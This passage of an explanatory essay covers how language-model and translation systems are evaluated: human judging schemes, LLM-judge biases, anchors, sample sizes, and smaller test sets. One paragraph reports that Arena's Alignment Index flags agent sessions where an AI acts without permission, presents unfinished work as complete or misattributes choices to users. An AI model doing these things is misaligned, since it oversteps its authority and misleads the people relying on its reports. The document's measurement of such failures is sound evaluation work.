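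For most of the following decade, judges ranked up to five translations at a time from best to worst. This seemed efficient because a ranking of five gives ten pairwise comparisons, but judges still often disagreed, and the number of possible pairs grew quickly as more systems entered. The rankings also couldn't show whether the winner was good or whether translation had improved since the year before.

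WMT tried *direct assessment* in 2016 and made it the official method in 2017. A judge sees one translation and moves a slider between 0 and 100 to show how well it conveys the meaning. The organisers hid repeated and deliberately damaged translations among the real ones and excluded judges who didn't score them sensibly. To allow for strict and lenient judges, they also subtracted each judge's average from that judge's scores and divided by the standard deviation. This made the ranking fairer, but the standardised scores no longer showed how good a translation was, because a zero means only that it received that judge's average score. WMT also published the raw averages.

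The next problem was the judges' attention and expertise. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators to mark each error in WMT translations and label its type and severity, a method called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' scores, and the experts clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. An MQM score is easier to interpret than a slider position because it is a weighted count of errors that anyone can look up.

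MQM is slow and needs trained experts. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a cheaper version. The judge highlights each error and marks it as minor or major, without naming its type, and then scores the whole translation from 0 to 100. WMT adopted this method in 2024 and used it again for most language pairs in 2025.

WMT therefore returned to scoring, but judges now highlight errors first. Early judges chose a number with little guidance, whereas a judge who has just highlighted two major errors can base the score on them. Shah and colleagues tested the earlier kind of scoring, so their results may not apply to the newer one.

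### Language models as judges

A language model doesn't get tired, and it can score thousands of outputs with the same instructions. Some of the reasons for having human judges compare outputs rather than score them are therefore weaker for model judges. Comparisons also have their own problems.

Judges that compare outputs can show *position bias*, a tendency to choose an output because of where it appears. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Judging the Judges* that this bias varies across models and tasks and depends strongly on the difference in quality between the two outputs. It most affects close comparisons, which are the ones a ranking most needs to get right. Evaluators usually run each comparison in both orders, which stops either system from benefiting but doesn't remove all the error. If a judge picks the first output regardless of quality in a fifth of cases, running both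 orders keeps the systems in the correct order but reduces a true win rate of 64% to 61%, and a lead of 100 Elo points to 79.

Comparisons can also magnify a judge's bias toward superficial features. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote poorer outputs to include features that language-model judges favour but that don't make an answer better. The judges reversed their preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, while only about 9% of judgements changed with direct scoring. This may be because a judge that must choose between two answers that look similar will use any difference it can find.

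A judge's choices can also form a *preference cycle*, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of ratings can represent this, because A's rating would have to be higher than itself. *TrustJudge* (Wang et al., 2025) reports cycles or contradictory ties in about 15% of the cases checked with Llama 3.1 70B (2024) as the judge. In about 23% of cases, the same judge preferred the output that it had scored lower. This happens partly because a five-point scale gives the same score to outputs that the judge can tell apart.

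Cycles matter most when a benchmark compares every system with a single opponent. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that the ranking then depends on which opponent the evaluator picks. When they compared every pair of systems and combined the results with the Bradley–Terry model, Kendall's tau with Arena's ranking rose from 0.82 to 0.86.

A cycle doesn't always mean that the judge made a mistake. Suppose three systems answer three items, and the judge ranks the outputs correctly every time:

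| Item | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Pairwise comparisons can form a cycle in which system A beats B on two items out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The Bradley–Terry model then gives all three the same rating. Average scores can't form a cycle, because numbers have a fixed order, but they separate these three systems only if the sizes of the wins differ.

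Direct scoring has a different weakness because the level of the scores depends on how the evaluator words the standard. Arena's Alignment Index uses language models to flag sessions in which an AI agent did something without permission, presented unfinished work as complete or attributed a choice to the user that the user never made. In November 2026, Arena began having judges from several laboratories read each sampled session in full, and it tightened the rules for ambiguous cases. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, reports that measured failure rates generally rose while the rankings stayed "broadly consistent". Readers who took the old rates as absolute levels would have thought the agents safer than the new rates suggest.

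### What an anchor can restore

An *anchor* is something that stays fixed while the systems under test change. How much an anchor restores depends on what the evaluator knows about it.

Fixing the rating of one familiar system at 1,000 stops the numbers from drifting. If a leaderboard instead sets the average rating to 1,000, existing systems' ratings rise when weak systems join, even if none has improved. Scores can drift too. Arena ranks AI agents without pairwise votes, using signals from individual sessions, such as whether the user approved the result. However, it originally reported each model's performance relative to a baseline made up of the models on the site. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time is 10 points above the baseline if the other models average 60%, but only 5 points above it if their average rises to 65%. In November 2026 Arena tied these scores to a set of established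 models, so that a score doesn't fall just because the field gets better. It also lets readers see the raw values. Only the raw values show absolute performance, since a comparison with fixed models of unknown quality is still relative.

Comparisons with an anchor reveal a system's absolute quality only if the anchor's quality is known. Suppose an editor answers 500 customer messages with replies that only just meet the company's standard, and the judge compares each system's replies with the editor's. If system A's reply is better on 80% of the messages, about 80% of A's replies are acceptable. If A's reply were better on only 20%, the company would know not to use A, even if it had beaten every other system. The method works only if the editor's replies are borderline and the judge has no preference for machine-written text. It also measures only the share of replies above the standard,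 not how far above or below it they are.

Systems with known metric values can serve as anchors too, but at least two are needed because a rating gap doesn't translate directly into a difference in metric values. Suppose careful human scoring shows that two older systems give acceptable replies 60% and 90% of the time, and their ratings are 1,000 and 1,200. A new system rated 1,100 probably has a rate between those two. The estimate is 75% if the rate rises linearly with the rating, or 79% if the log-odds do. A system rated 1,400 lies outside the range of the anchors, so any estimate of its rate is mostly a guess.

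A reference output used as an anchor also becomes less useful as systems improve. Once every new system beats it on 99% of items, comparing against it can no longer distinguish them, and the evaluator has to write a reference that is harder to beat and measure its quality again.

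## How many judgements does each goal take?

An evaluator estimating a metric value chooses how precise the estimate should be, and that determines the number of items needed. For a ranking, the number also depends on how close the systems are, which nobody knows before the test, so the evaluator has less control over it.

### Items for a level

To keep a 95% confidence interval within a margin E of the score, the evaluator sets 1.96 standard errors equal to E and solves for n. For a metric that is always 0 or 1, this gives:

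n = 1.96² × μ(1 − μ)/E²

The evaluator must first guess μ, perhaps from an older system's results. A poor guess does limited harm because μ(1 − μ) never exceeds 0.25.

System A, which writes replies to customers, has a level of 80%. Estimating that level to within 2 points takes 3.84 × 0.16/0.0004, or about 1,537 items. Estimating it to within 1 point takes four times as many, or about 6,150. An evaluator with no idea of A's level would plan for 2,401 items to estimate it to within 2 points.

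Rare failures need a tighter margin. The publisher who accepts unsupported claims in at most 2% of summaries could estimate an error rate of 2% to within 2 points with 189 items, but an interval from 0% to 4% would be too wide to be useful for checking that limit. Narrowing the margin to half a point takes about 3,000 items.

Items can be expensive to label. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students and attorneys labelled at an estimated cost of about $2 million. At the same price per contract, labelling 1,537 contracts would cost about $6 million.

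### Items for a difference

A test for a difference can fail in two ways. It can find a difference between equal systems, which researchers usually allow 5% of the time, or it can miss a real one. *Power* is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size, and the usual target is 80%. If each system answers each item once, the formula that Miller gives for the number of items becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

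Here δ is the difference the evaluator wants to detect, and V is the variance of the difference on a single item. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 raises the power to 80%. Without the 0.84, the expected difference would be exactly at the threshold for statistical significance, so the test would detect it only half the time.

V depends on whether the systems answer the same items. If A and B answer separate sets, their variances add up:

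V = μ(A)(1 − μ(A)) + μ(B)(1 − μ(B)) = 0.16 + 0.1824 = 0.3424

Detecting the 4-point gap between 80% and 76% then takes 7.84 × 0.3424/0.0016, or about 1,678 items for each system.

If they answer the same items, the evaluator can subtract B's score from A's on each one. The result is 0 if both replies are acceptable or neither is, 1 if only A's is, and −1 if only B's is. Its square is 1 where the systems disagree and 0 everywhere else, so the average square is d, the share of items on which they disagree. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

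V = d − δ²

Suppose only A's reply is acceptable on 8% of items and only B's on 4%. The systems then disagree on 12% of items, V is 0.1184, and the evaluator needs about 580 items. Fewer items are needed because the error from items that are easy or hard for both systems cancels out. For any metric, the shared-item variance is V(A) + V(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B), where the covariance is positive if the two systems tend to do well on the same items.

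| Goal | Design | Items | Scores to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's level, to within 2 points | A alone | 1,537 | 1,537 |
| Detect a 4-point gap | Shared items | 580 | 1,160 |
| Detect a 4-point gap | Separate items | 1,678 each | 3,356 |
| Detect a 1-point gap | Shared items | 9,400 | 18,800 |

A judge who compares the two replies directly makes one judgement per item, so 580 comparisons could replace 1,160 scores. This works only if the judge can declare a tie. If the judge must always choose, and picks at random on the 88% of items where the replies are equally good, the added noise would raise the number of comparisons needed to detect the same gap to about 4,900.

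### Distant systems and close ones

Halving the gap between two systems roughly quadruples the number of items needed to rank them. If a third system, C, writes acceptable replies only 50% of the time and disagrees with A on 34% of items, about 22 shared items are enough to detect that A is better. If C were instead one point behind A and disagreed with it on 12% of items, the evaluator would need 9,400 items, about six times as many as for estimating A's level to within 2 points. With 12% disagreement, the two goals take the same number of items when the gap is about 2.5 points. A full ranking needs as many items as it takes to separate the closest pair of neighbours.

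Picking the better system takes fewer items than showing that it is better. With 200 shared items, A comes out ahead of B in about 95% of tests, but its lead is statistically significant in only about 38%. If the systems cost the same and a team must use one of them, 200 items may be enough. A researcher who wants to publish the claim that A beats B should plan for 580.

Published tests often fall short of these numbers. Detecting a 2-point gap between systems scoring near 80% takes about 2,300 shared items if the systems disagree on 12% of them, or about 6,500 separate items for each system. Chandrahas warns that a gap this size on a few thousand items is often within the noise, and cites a 2020 finding that many standard test sets were too small to detect the improvements papers claimed.

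Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, after an example in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. The example assumes that both systems' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Those assumptions give a variance of 1/12, but Miller's calculation uses 1/9, so the example should require about 730 questions. Even 1,000 questions would be far too few to detect a 1-point gap.

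### How often systems disagree

The figure of 580 depends on the assumption that A and B disagree on 12% of items. The lowest possible disagreement rate is 4%, which occurs if A's reply is acceptable wherever B's is. The evaluator would then need only 188 items.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports the variance of the difference for more than 100,000 pairs of language models. For models of similar accuracy p, this variance was usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of one model's score. At 80% accuracy it is 0.16, so the two models disagree on about 16% of items and the test needs 784 items. All the data come from tests that mark answers as correct or incorrect, so the rule may not hold for ratings of qualities such as fluency.

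Disagreement also varies by benchmark. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) studies whether compressed models, which need less memory, perform as well as the originals. The median disagreement rate was 14% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA, a harder test. According to the paper, showing that a compressed model is within 2 points of the original takes 2,164 items on MMLU and 749 on GPQA.

Those figures match a calculation that gives an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point loss and a separate 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point gain. For an 80% chance of ruling out both, the numbers rise to about 3,000 and 1,040. A buyer who wants to switch to a cheaper system needs this kind of test. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two systems are equally good, because a test with too few items usually won't find one.

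### Related items and small tests

The formulas assume that items are independent. Ten messages from one customer are less informative than ten from different customers, because a system that misunderstands one of them will probably misunderstand others. If each source supplies m items, and results on items from the same source have correlation ρ, the evaluator should multiply n by the *design effect*:

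design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five messages per customer and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so estimating A's level to within 2 points takes about 3,400 items instead of 1,537. The increase can be much larger. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error, and bringing it back down would take about nine times as many items.

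Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether evaluators can predict this loss of precision before they run a benchmark. One benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, generates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points for ten problems from each of ten templates.

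The other main test used SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 software projects. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Published results for ten other systems predicted the increase in the standard deviation to within 3% for a typical system, as long as the calculation allowed for the limited number of projects and tasks.

Related items should be less of a problem when comparing two systems than when estimating one system's metric value. When Qiu adjusted for task difficulty, the typical correlation within a project fell from 0.034 to 0.012, so much of the correlation came from some projects having harder tasks. Difficulty that both systems share cancels out in a comparison.

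Evaluators can also fit one statistical model to all the results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can estimate each item's difficulty and separate the sources of variance, both of which help in planning the next test.

Small tests need a different interval from the usual one, which relies on the central limit theorem. The theorem implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual 95% intervals from tests of 100 items contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a system gets every item right, the usual interval has no width, as if its true accuracy were certain to be 100%. For tests with fewer than a few hundred items, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula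 that avoids this problem.

The choice of interval matters most for rare errors. If a summariser makes no unsupported claims in 100 summaries, the Wilson interval for its error rate runs from 0% to 3.7%, so the publisher can't yet conclude that it meets the 2% limit. For a summariser with 9 faulty summaries in 500, using the Wilson interval changes the range from 0.6%–3.0% to 0.9%–3.4%.

### Looking only for the best system

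Comparing every pair of systems equally often takes many more judgements as systems are added, because k systems form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Sixteen systems form 120 pairs, and only 15 of them include the best system. An evaluator who only wants to find the best system can stop comparing the weak ones early.

*Active Evaluation* (Mohankumar and Khapra, 2022) did this with *dueling bandits*, algorithms that repeatedly choose two options to compare. At each step, the algorithm picks two systems and a judge compares their outputs for one random item. The algorithm then uses the win, loss or tie to choose the next pair.

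RMED, the algorithm that did best overall, estimates how likely each system is to be the top one, meaning the one that would win more than half of its comparisons against each of the others. It uses these estimates to choose a system, then picks the opponent most likely to beat it. Most judgements therefore go to the leading candidates and their closest rivals.

Mohankumar and Khapra tried 13 algorithms on 13 sets of human judgements. These covered translation, summarisation, paraphrasing, grammar correction and turning data into text, with 7 to 28 systems in each set. They ran each algorithm 200 times and counted how many judgements it needed before it named the right system in at least 190 runs. Four of the results show the range:

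| Data | Systems | Uniform comparison | RMED | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2015, Finnish to English | 14 | 2,837 | 1,707 | 40% |
| TL;DR summaries | 11 | 5,893 | 1,162 | 80% |
| E2E, data to text | 16 | 65,739 | 3,753 | 94% |
| ParaBank paraphrases | 28 | 825,211 | 24,132 | 97% |

RMED saved 80% on average. In a further test on subsets of the ParaBank systems, its cost grew in proportion to the number of systems, while the cost of uniform comparison grew with the square. (The E2E data contain only 17,089 judgements, so the simulations must have used some of them more than once.)

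Other algorithms were less reliable. On the E2E data, Interleaved Filtering needed 718,492 judgements, about 11 times as many as uniform comparison. Beat the Mean needed 2,541, fewer than RMED, but on three other datasets it had not met the target after a million judgements.

The researchers cut the number of human judgements by a further 89% on average by using an automatic metric to replace human judgements where its predictions were confident and to eliminate systems with poor scores. On the E2E data, 40 human judgements were enough. This works only if the metric is good. On the summarisation data, every metric they tried predicted human choices worse than chance, so they left that dataset out.

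RMED saves judgements by making few comparisons with weak systems, so it gives little information about them. Twenty-two items may be enough to rule out C, but they only narrow its level to between about 29% and 71%, and they may not show whether it ranks eighth or twelfth. Comparisons don't give a level for the winner either. An evaluator who needs the winner's level can score it directly on new items, which still takes far fewer judgements than scoring all sixteen systems.

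RMED also assumes that a top system exists. One did in all 13 datasets, but an evaluator can't check this in advance. If three systems form a preference cycle, none of them qualifies. Some algorithms look instead for the system that beats the most others, which doesn't help here because each of the three beats one. They also need more judgements, at least 15,065 on the E2E data.

In practice, an evaluator has to decide when to stop collecting judgements. Mohankumar and Khapra could count the judgements needed because they already knew which system was best. An evaluator who doesn't know might need many more to be confident, especially if the top two systems are nearly tied. An evaluator could reasonably stop once the remaining candidates are so close that picking the wrong one would do little harm.

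### Getting more from each item

When new items are hard to find, an evaluator can have each system answer the same item several times and average the results. This reduces the noise from variation in a system's answers, but not the noise from the choice of items. Wang found that variation in the answers is usually the larger source of noise in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different if the evaluator ignores the pairing. Either pairing the scores or averaging repeated answers lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

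Averaging scores over several replies to each item reduces the number of items needed, but not the number of judgements. Suppose four-fifths of the variance in the difference between A and B comes from variation in their replies. If each system writes four replies to every message, the evaluator needs 232 messages instead of 580, but has to score 1,856 replies instead of 1,160. That is worthwhile only if replies are easy to judge and items are hard to obtain. Wang also warns against using the spread between repeated runs as the error in a score, because it leaves out the error from the choice of items.

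Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, use comparisons to estimate accuracy more precisely. The model under test answers each question as usual. It also reads two solutions by other models and picks the better one. A separate model sees the question, the two solutions and the choice, and predicts the probability that the tested model answers correctly. Repeating this with ten more pairs of solutions gives an average prediction for the question. Then:

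corrected score = score + average prediction − prediction from the first pair

Suppose the tested model answers correctly and scores 1. If the prediction is 0.7 from the first pair and 0.6 on average, the corrected score is 1 − (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.9. A model that chose unusually well may also have scored higher by chance, and the correction removes some of that chance gain. The corrections average zero over many repetitions, so they don't bias the estimate even if the predictions are poor.

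Dong and colleagues tested ten models on 50 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and treated accuracy on all 198 as the true value. When GPT-5 mini wrote both solutions, the correction reduced the mean absolute error from 5.2 points to 2.3. In a test using 15 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the correction brought the estimate closer to the full-test score for eight of the ten models.

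Better estimates didn't always give the right winner. The uncorrected scores on the 50 questions put DeepSeek-V3.2 first, although it was third on the full set. The correction put the right model, Gemini 3 Flash, first when GPT-5 mini wrote both solutions, but not when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote one of them.

In another test, one answer and 11 comparisons per question gave a more accurate estimate than 12 answers per question for four of five models. The count of 12 excludes the work of the models that write the solutions and make the predictions.

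It is unclear why the method works this well. The proof that it reduces noise requires a model's choice to give some information about its answer that the question alone doesn't. Dong and colleagues built this link into their simulations and argue that it exists in practice because the same model makes the choice and writes the answer. But the model chooses and answers in response to separate prompts. If the two runs are independent, the choice gives no extra information about the answer, and the correction should only add noise. All ten models answered the same 50 questions, so their improvements aren't ten independent successes, although a repeat with a different set of AIME problems also improved the estimates for all five models tested.

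The method needs questions with known answers. It can't fix a benchmark that tests the wrong thing or remove differences in how evaluators run the test. Dong and colleagues list four accuracy figures for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B on GPQA Diamond: 40.2%, 55.7%, 59.1% and 65.2%. With 198 questions, a 95% interval extends about 7 points either side of a score. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain a range of 25 points, and more questions would not make the evaluators' scores agree.

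## Can a smaller test set give the right ranking and the right values?

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator draws new items at random. Often the items already exist, and there are more than the evaluator can afford to use. Running one model on HELM, a Stanford benchmark that covers many language tasks, can cost more than $10,000. Evaluators therefore look for a subset that puts the systems in the same order as the full test does, or one that predicts each system's full-test score. A subset that does one can fail at the other.

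### Two aims and two measures

To check a subset, an evaluator needs some systems that have already answered every item. If the aim is a ranking, the evaluator orders these systems by their subset scores and compares that order with the full-test order. Kendall's tau measures the agreement, but many studies use *Spearman's rank correlation*, the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Like tau, it runs from −1 to 1, but it tends to be higher for the same two rankings. Tau is easier to interpret because (tau + 1)/2 is the share of pairs of systems in the right order, as *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) explains. A tau of 0.80 therefore means that 90% of pairs are in the right order.

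If the aim is to predict scores, the usual measure is the mean absolute error between the predicted and full-test scores. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast AI agents operate a computer, reports both measures for subsets of two tests:

| Test | Tasks in subset | Spearman's correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 49 | 0.967 | 4.36 points |
| OSWorld | 50 | 0.983 | 2.16 points |
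| OSWorld | 51 | 1.000 | 4.21 points |
| OSWorld2 | 51 | 0.964 | 1.70 points |
| OSWorld2 | 52 | 0.964 | 1.33 points |
| OSWorld2 | 53 | 0.964 | 0.74 points |

The 51-task OSWorld subset ranks the agents perfectly, but its scores have almost twice the error of those from 50 tasks. On OSWorld2, the error more than halves while the rank correlation stays the same. The changes in order are small. In a ranking of nine agents, for example, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.983.

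Both measures use the full test as the ground truth, which makes a subset look more accurate than it is. Suppose system A scores 80% on 1,000 items. The score on a random half of them has a standard error of 1.3 points as an estimate of the full-test score, but 1.8 points as an estimate of A's underlying accuracy, because the full test is itself a sample. Likewise for rankings, Hardy and colleagues found that 15 tasks per benchmark gave a Spearman's correlation of 0.93 with the complete ranking of AI agents, at 82% lower cost, but they note that this doesn't show the complete ranking is valid.

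### Fewer items, but not fewer datasets

An early systematic study of the problem was *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, which Perlitz and colleagues presented at the NAACL conference in 2024. They used HELM results for 37 models on 16 scenarios, each of which is a kind of task with its own data and metric. To find out how much the results depended on the designers' choices, they drew new sets of items, datasets or scenarios at random from the existing ones, 1,000 times over, and recalculated the results. They checked three things separately:

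- for the best model, how often the top two models swapped places;
- for the full ranking, Kendall's tau with the original ranking;
- for model quality, how much each model's overall score changed.

HELM's overall score is a mean win rate, which depends on the other models in the test, so even the check on quality doesn't test whether a smaller test set gives the right metric values.

Using a tenth of the items hardly changed the ranking. With about 10 items per scenario, a 400-fold cut, the models still fell into the same small groups. But which model came first was unreliable even with every item, and it remained so when the researchers removed the leader and repeated the check on the rest. Neighbours elsewhere in the ranking also often swapped places. For models two places apart, a quarter of the computation kept the error rate below 5%, and for models further apart a hundredth was enough.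 This fits the arithmetic of the previous section, in which closer systems need more items to tell apart.

Changing the scenarios affected the results much more than changing the items. A different, equally reasonable set of 16 scenarios would probably have given HELM a different winner, ranking and scores. HELM has about 65,000 items but only 16 scenarios, so it samples items well but kinds of task poorly. An evaluator who needs to save money should therefore keep every scenario and use fewer items from each.

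The same reasoning applies to prompts. HELM ran each item with three different prompts. Perlitz and colleagues found that using more items, each with one randomly chosen prompt, was more reliable for the same number of model calls. Results on the same item are related, so running it again with another prompt adds less information than running a new item.

The researchers used these findings to design Flash-HELM, which places a new model in an existing ranking. They assumed that many people care whether a model ranks first or third, but few care whether it ranks 28th or 31st. The evaluator starts with 20 items per scenario. If the model ranks around 20th or lower, knowing its rank to within four places is enough and testing stops. Otherwise the evaluator moves on to 50 items per scenario, then 200, 1,000 and finally all of them. The rank must be correct to within three places for ranks 10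 to 19, two for ranks 5 to 9 and one near the top.

For seven models not used in the researchers' analysis, Flash-HELM gave ranks close to the full benchmark's, with up to 200 times less computation. Like RMED, it saves the most computation on weak models, so it gives little information about their metric values.

### Choosing items for people to judge

A random subset contains many items on which every system does equally well, and these do little to separate the systems. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) tried to choose better ones in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* They assumed that the systems had already written their outputs and that an automatic metric had scored them, but that nobody had yet paid for human judgements. They tested five ways of choosing which items people should judge:

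- *difficulty* picks items with the lowest average metric score;
- *variance* picks items on which the systems' metric scores differ most;
- *consistency* picks items on which the metric's order of the systems best matches its order over the whole test;
- *diversity* picks items on which the systems' outputs are least alike;
- *item response theory*, a method from educational testing, estimates how hard each item is and how sharply it separates strong from weak systems, and the selector multiplies the two.

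To compare each subset with the full test, they used *soft pairwise accuracy*. For every pair of systems, the evaluator tests whether A is better than B, once on the full test and once on the subset. Each test gives a p-value. Here a value near 0 means that A is clearly ahead, a value near 1 means that B is, and a value near 0.5 means that they are almost tied. Then:

soft pairwise accuracy = average over all pairs of 1 − |p(full test) − p(subset)|

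Suppose p is 0.45 on the full test and 0.55 on the subset. Ordinary pairwise accuracy gives this pair a score of 0 because the order has changed, but the soft version gives it 0.90 because the systems were almost tied both times. If p is 0.02 on the full test and 0.40 on the subset, the order is the same, so ordinary accuracy gives a score of 1. The soft version gives 0.62 because the subset provides much weaker evidence that A is better.

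On nine language pairs from the 2023 WMT translation contest, random subsets averaged 91.6% and the consistency selector 93.4%. To match random selection, the consistency selector needed on average 71% as many items, for both translation and summarisation. That figure is relative to random subsets, although the paper's abstract describes it as getting the result of the whole test from about 70% of the data. An evaluator who would otherwise judge 200 random items could judge about 143 chosen ones.

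The saving depends on the metric. When Zouhar and colleagues chose items with BLEU or chrF, which only match strings of text, they did no better than random selection. Even with good metrics the gains were uneven, and on English-to-Chinese translation in 2024 random selection beat all five selectors. Contest organisers sometimes have to choose items before any system has produced output. A program that predicted diversity from the source text alone needed 79% as many items as random selection, while one that predicted difficulty needed 107%.

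The researchers advise against choosing items by difficulty. Hard items tend to take people longer to judge. Choosing items that were hard for one system in particular is also unfair, because it biases the results against that system and can change the ranking.

All five selectors also gave less accurate scores than random subsets did. Their mean absolute error was between 0.028 and 0.055, about 3.5 to 7 times the 0.008 for random subsets.

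### Why informative items give the wrong level

Suppose a company has 1,000 customer messages, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard, and can afford to judge replies to 100 of them. Hard messages separate the systems better, so it picks 80 hard ones and 20 easy ones at random from each group. On average, three systems would score as follows:

| System | Acceptable on easy messages | Acceptable on hard messages | Full-test score | Score on selected messages |
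|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| B | 88% | 28% | 76% | 40% |
| D | 96% | 21% | 81% | 36% |

The selection makes it easier to tell that A is better than B, because the difference between their scores grows from 4 points to 10. If A and B disagree on 6% of easy messages and 36% of hard ones, A comes out ahead in about 97% of tests on the selected messages, compared with 88% of tests on 100 random messages. But the scores are too low, by 30 points for A and 36 for B. The selection also moves D from first place to last, because D is best on the easy messages that make up most of the company's work.

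Weighting can correct the scores. The company judged one in 40 easy messages and two in five hard ones, so each easy message should count 40 times and each hard one 2.5 times. A wrote acceptable replies to 18 easy messages and 32 hard ones, which gives (18 × 40 + 32 × 2.5)/1,000, or 80%. The same calculation gives 76% for B and 81% for D.

But the corrected scores are noisier, because 20 easy messages now represent 800. A's weighted score has a standard error of about 5.5 points, compared with 4 points for the plain average of 100 random messages. The advantage in ranking disappears too, and A now comes out ahead of B only about 81% of the time. Zouhar and colleagues saw a similar loss in real data when they grouped similar source texts, judged one from each group and weighted it by group size. Soft pairwise accuracy fell from 92.3% without the weights to 91.5% with them.

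Weights work only if every item had some chance of selection. The five selectors take the highest-scoring items, so the rest have no chance, and nothing in the subset represents them. An evaluator who wants both an efficient ranking and usable scores can instead give every item some chance of selection, with a higher chance for informative items, and record those chances.

A selector can shift the scores without favouring hard items. Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, removed questions that were close in meaning to others. With 64–82% of the questions removed, the ranking of 66 language models still had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.98 with the full ranking, though random subsets of the same size came slightly closer on average. The removal also changed the mix of subjects. In one subset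 of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, mathematics fell from 12.5% of the questions to 6.4% and biology rose from 5.9% to 11.7%. A model that is better at biology than mathematics would score higher on that subset, even if its rank stayed the same. The study reports only agreement between rankings, so it doesn't show how far the scores moved.

### Predicting the full score from earlier systems

If earlier systems have answered every item, their results can help predict a new system's full-test score. Suppose 60 earlier systems have each answered 1,000 items. The evaluator picks 50 items and fits a regression, a formula that predicts the 60 known full-test scores from the systems' answers to those 50 items. The new system then answers only those 50 items, and the formula predicts its full-test score from its answers.

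Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. Each new model answered 50 items. The researchers first split the models at random, so that the new ones resembled the earlier ones. In a harder version, they used the weaker half of the models to predict the scores of the strongest 30%, because developers usually want to test a model that is better than its predecessors. These are the average errors, in percentage points, for four of the methods:

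| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Among similar models, regression on random items reduced the error by an average of 37% across the benchmarks. Searching through 10,000 sets of items for the best one increased the reduction only to 42%, so most of the gain came from the regression.

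With stronger models, regression had almost three times the error of a plain average. It had been fitted to weak models, and the patterns linking their answers to their scores didn't hold for strong ones. Quadrupling the number of items more than halved the plain average's error but hardly reduced the regression's, as one would expect if most of the regression's error is bias.

The exception was augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW. It uses earlier models' results to predict how the new model will do on each item, but only to adjust for an unusually easy or hard sample:

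estimate = score on tested items + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on untested items − average prediction on tested items)

Here n is the number of tested items and N the number in the full test. Suppose a model scores 60% on 50 of 1,000 items, and the predictions average 58% on those items and 63% on the rest. The tested items seem harder than the rest, so the estimate rises to 60 + 0.95 × 5, or about 64.8%. If the predictions are too low by the same amount on every item, that error cancels. AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks even for stronger models, but its error was only 13% lower with 50 items and 2% lower with 200.

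Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method beats a plain average of twice as many random items. Their averages support this for stronger models, where 100 random items gave an error of 3.1 points. For similar models, however, regression on 50 items gave an error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for 100 random items. Prediction can therefore be useful to a developer who compares many versions of one model, but a developer testing a new flagship would do better to use more items.

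Prediction error seems to depend more on how far a new model is from the earlier ones than on whether it is better or worse. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicted the science results of models from early 2026 by comparing them with older reference models. The error was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023. Errors also grew with distance when the references were newer than the models under test.

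Earlier results help most when the new system has answered very few items. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) predicted scores on 18 HELM tasks, including five translation tasks, from how closely a model's answers resembled those of other models. With one item per task, their method had a mean absolute error of 0.137, compared with 0.292 for the score on that item. With eight items, the plain score had the lower error, 0.092 compared with 0.109. A combination of methods had the lowest error in both cases, 0.126 with one item and 0.073 with eight.

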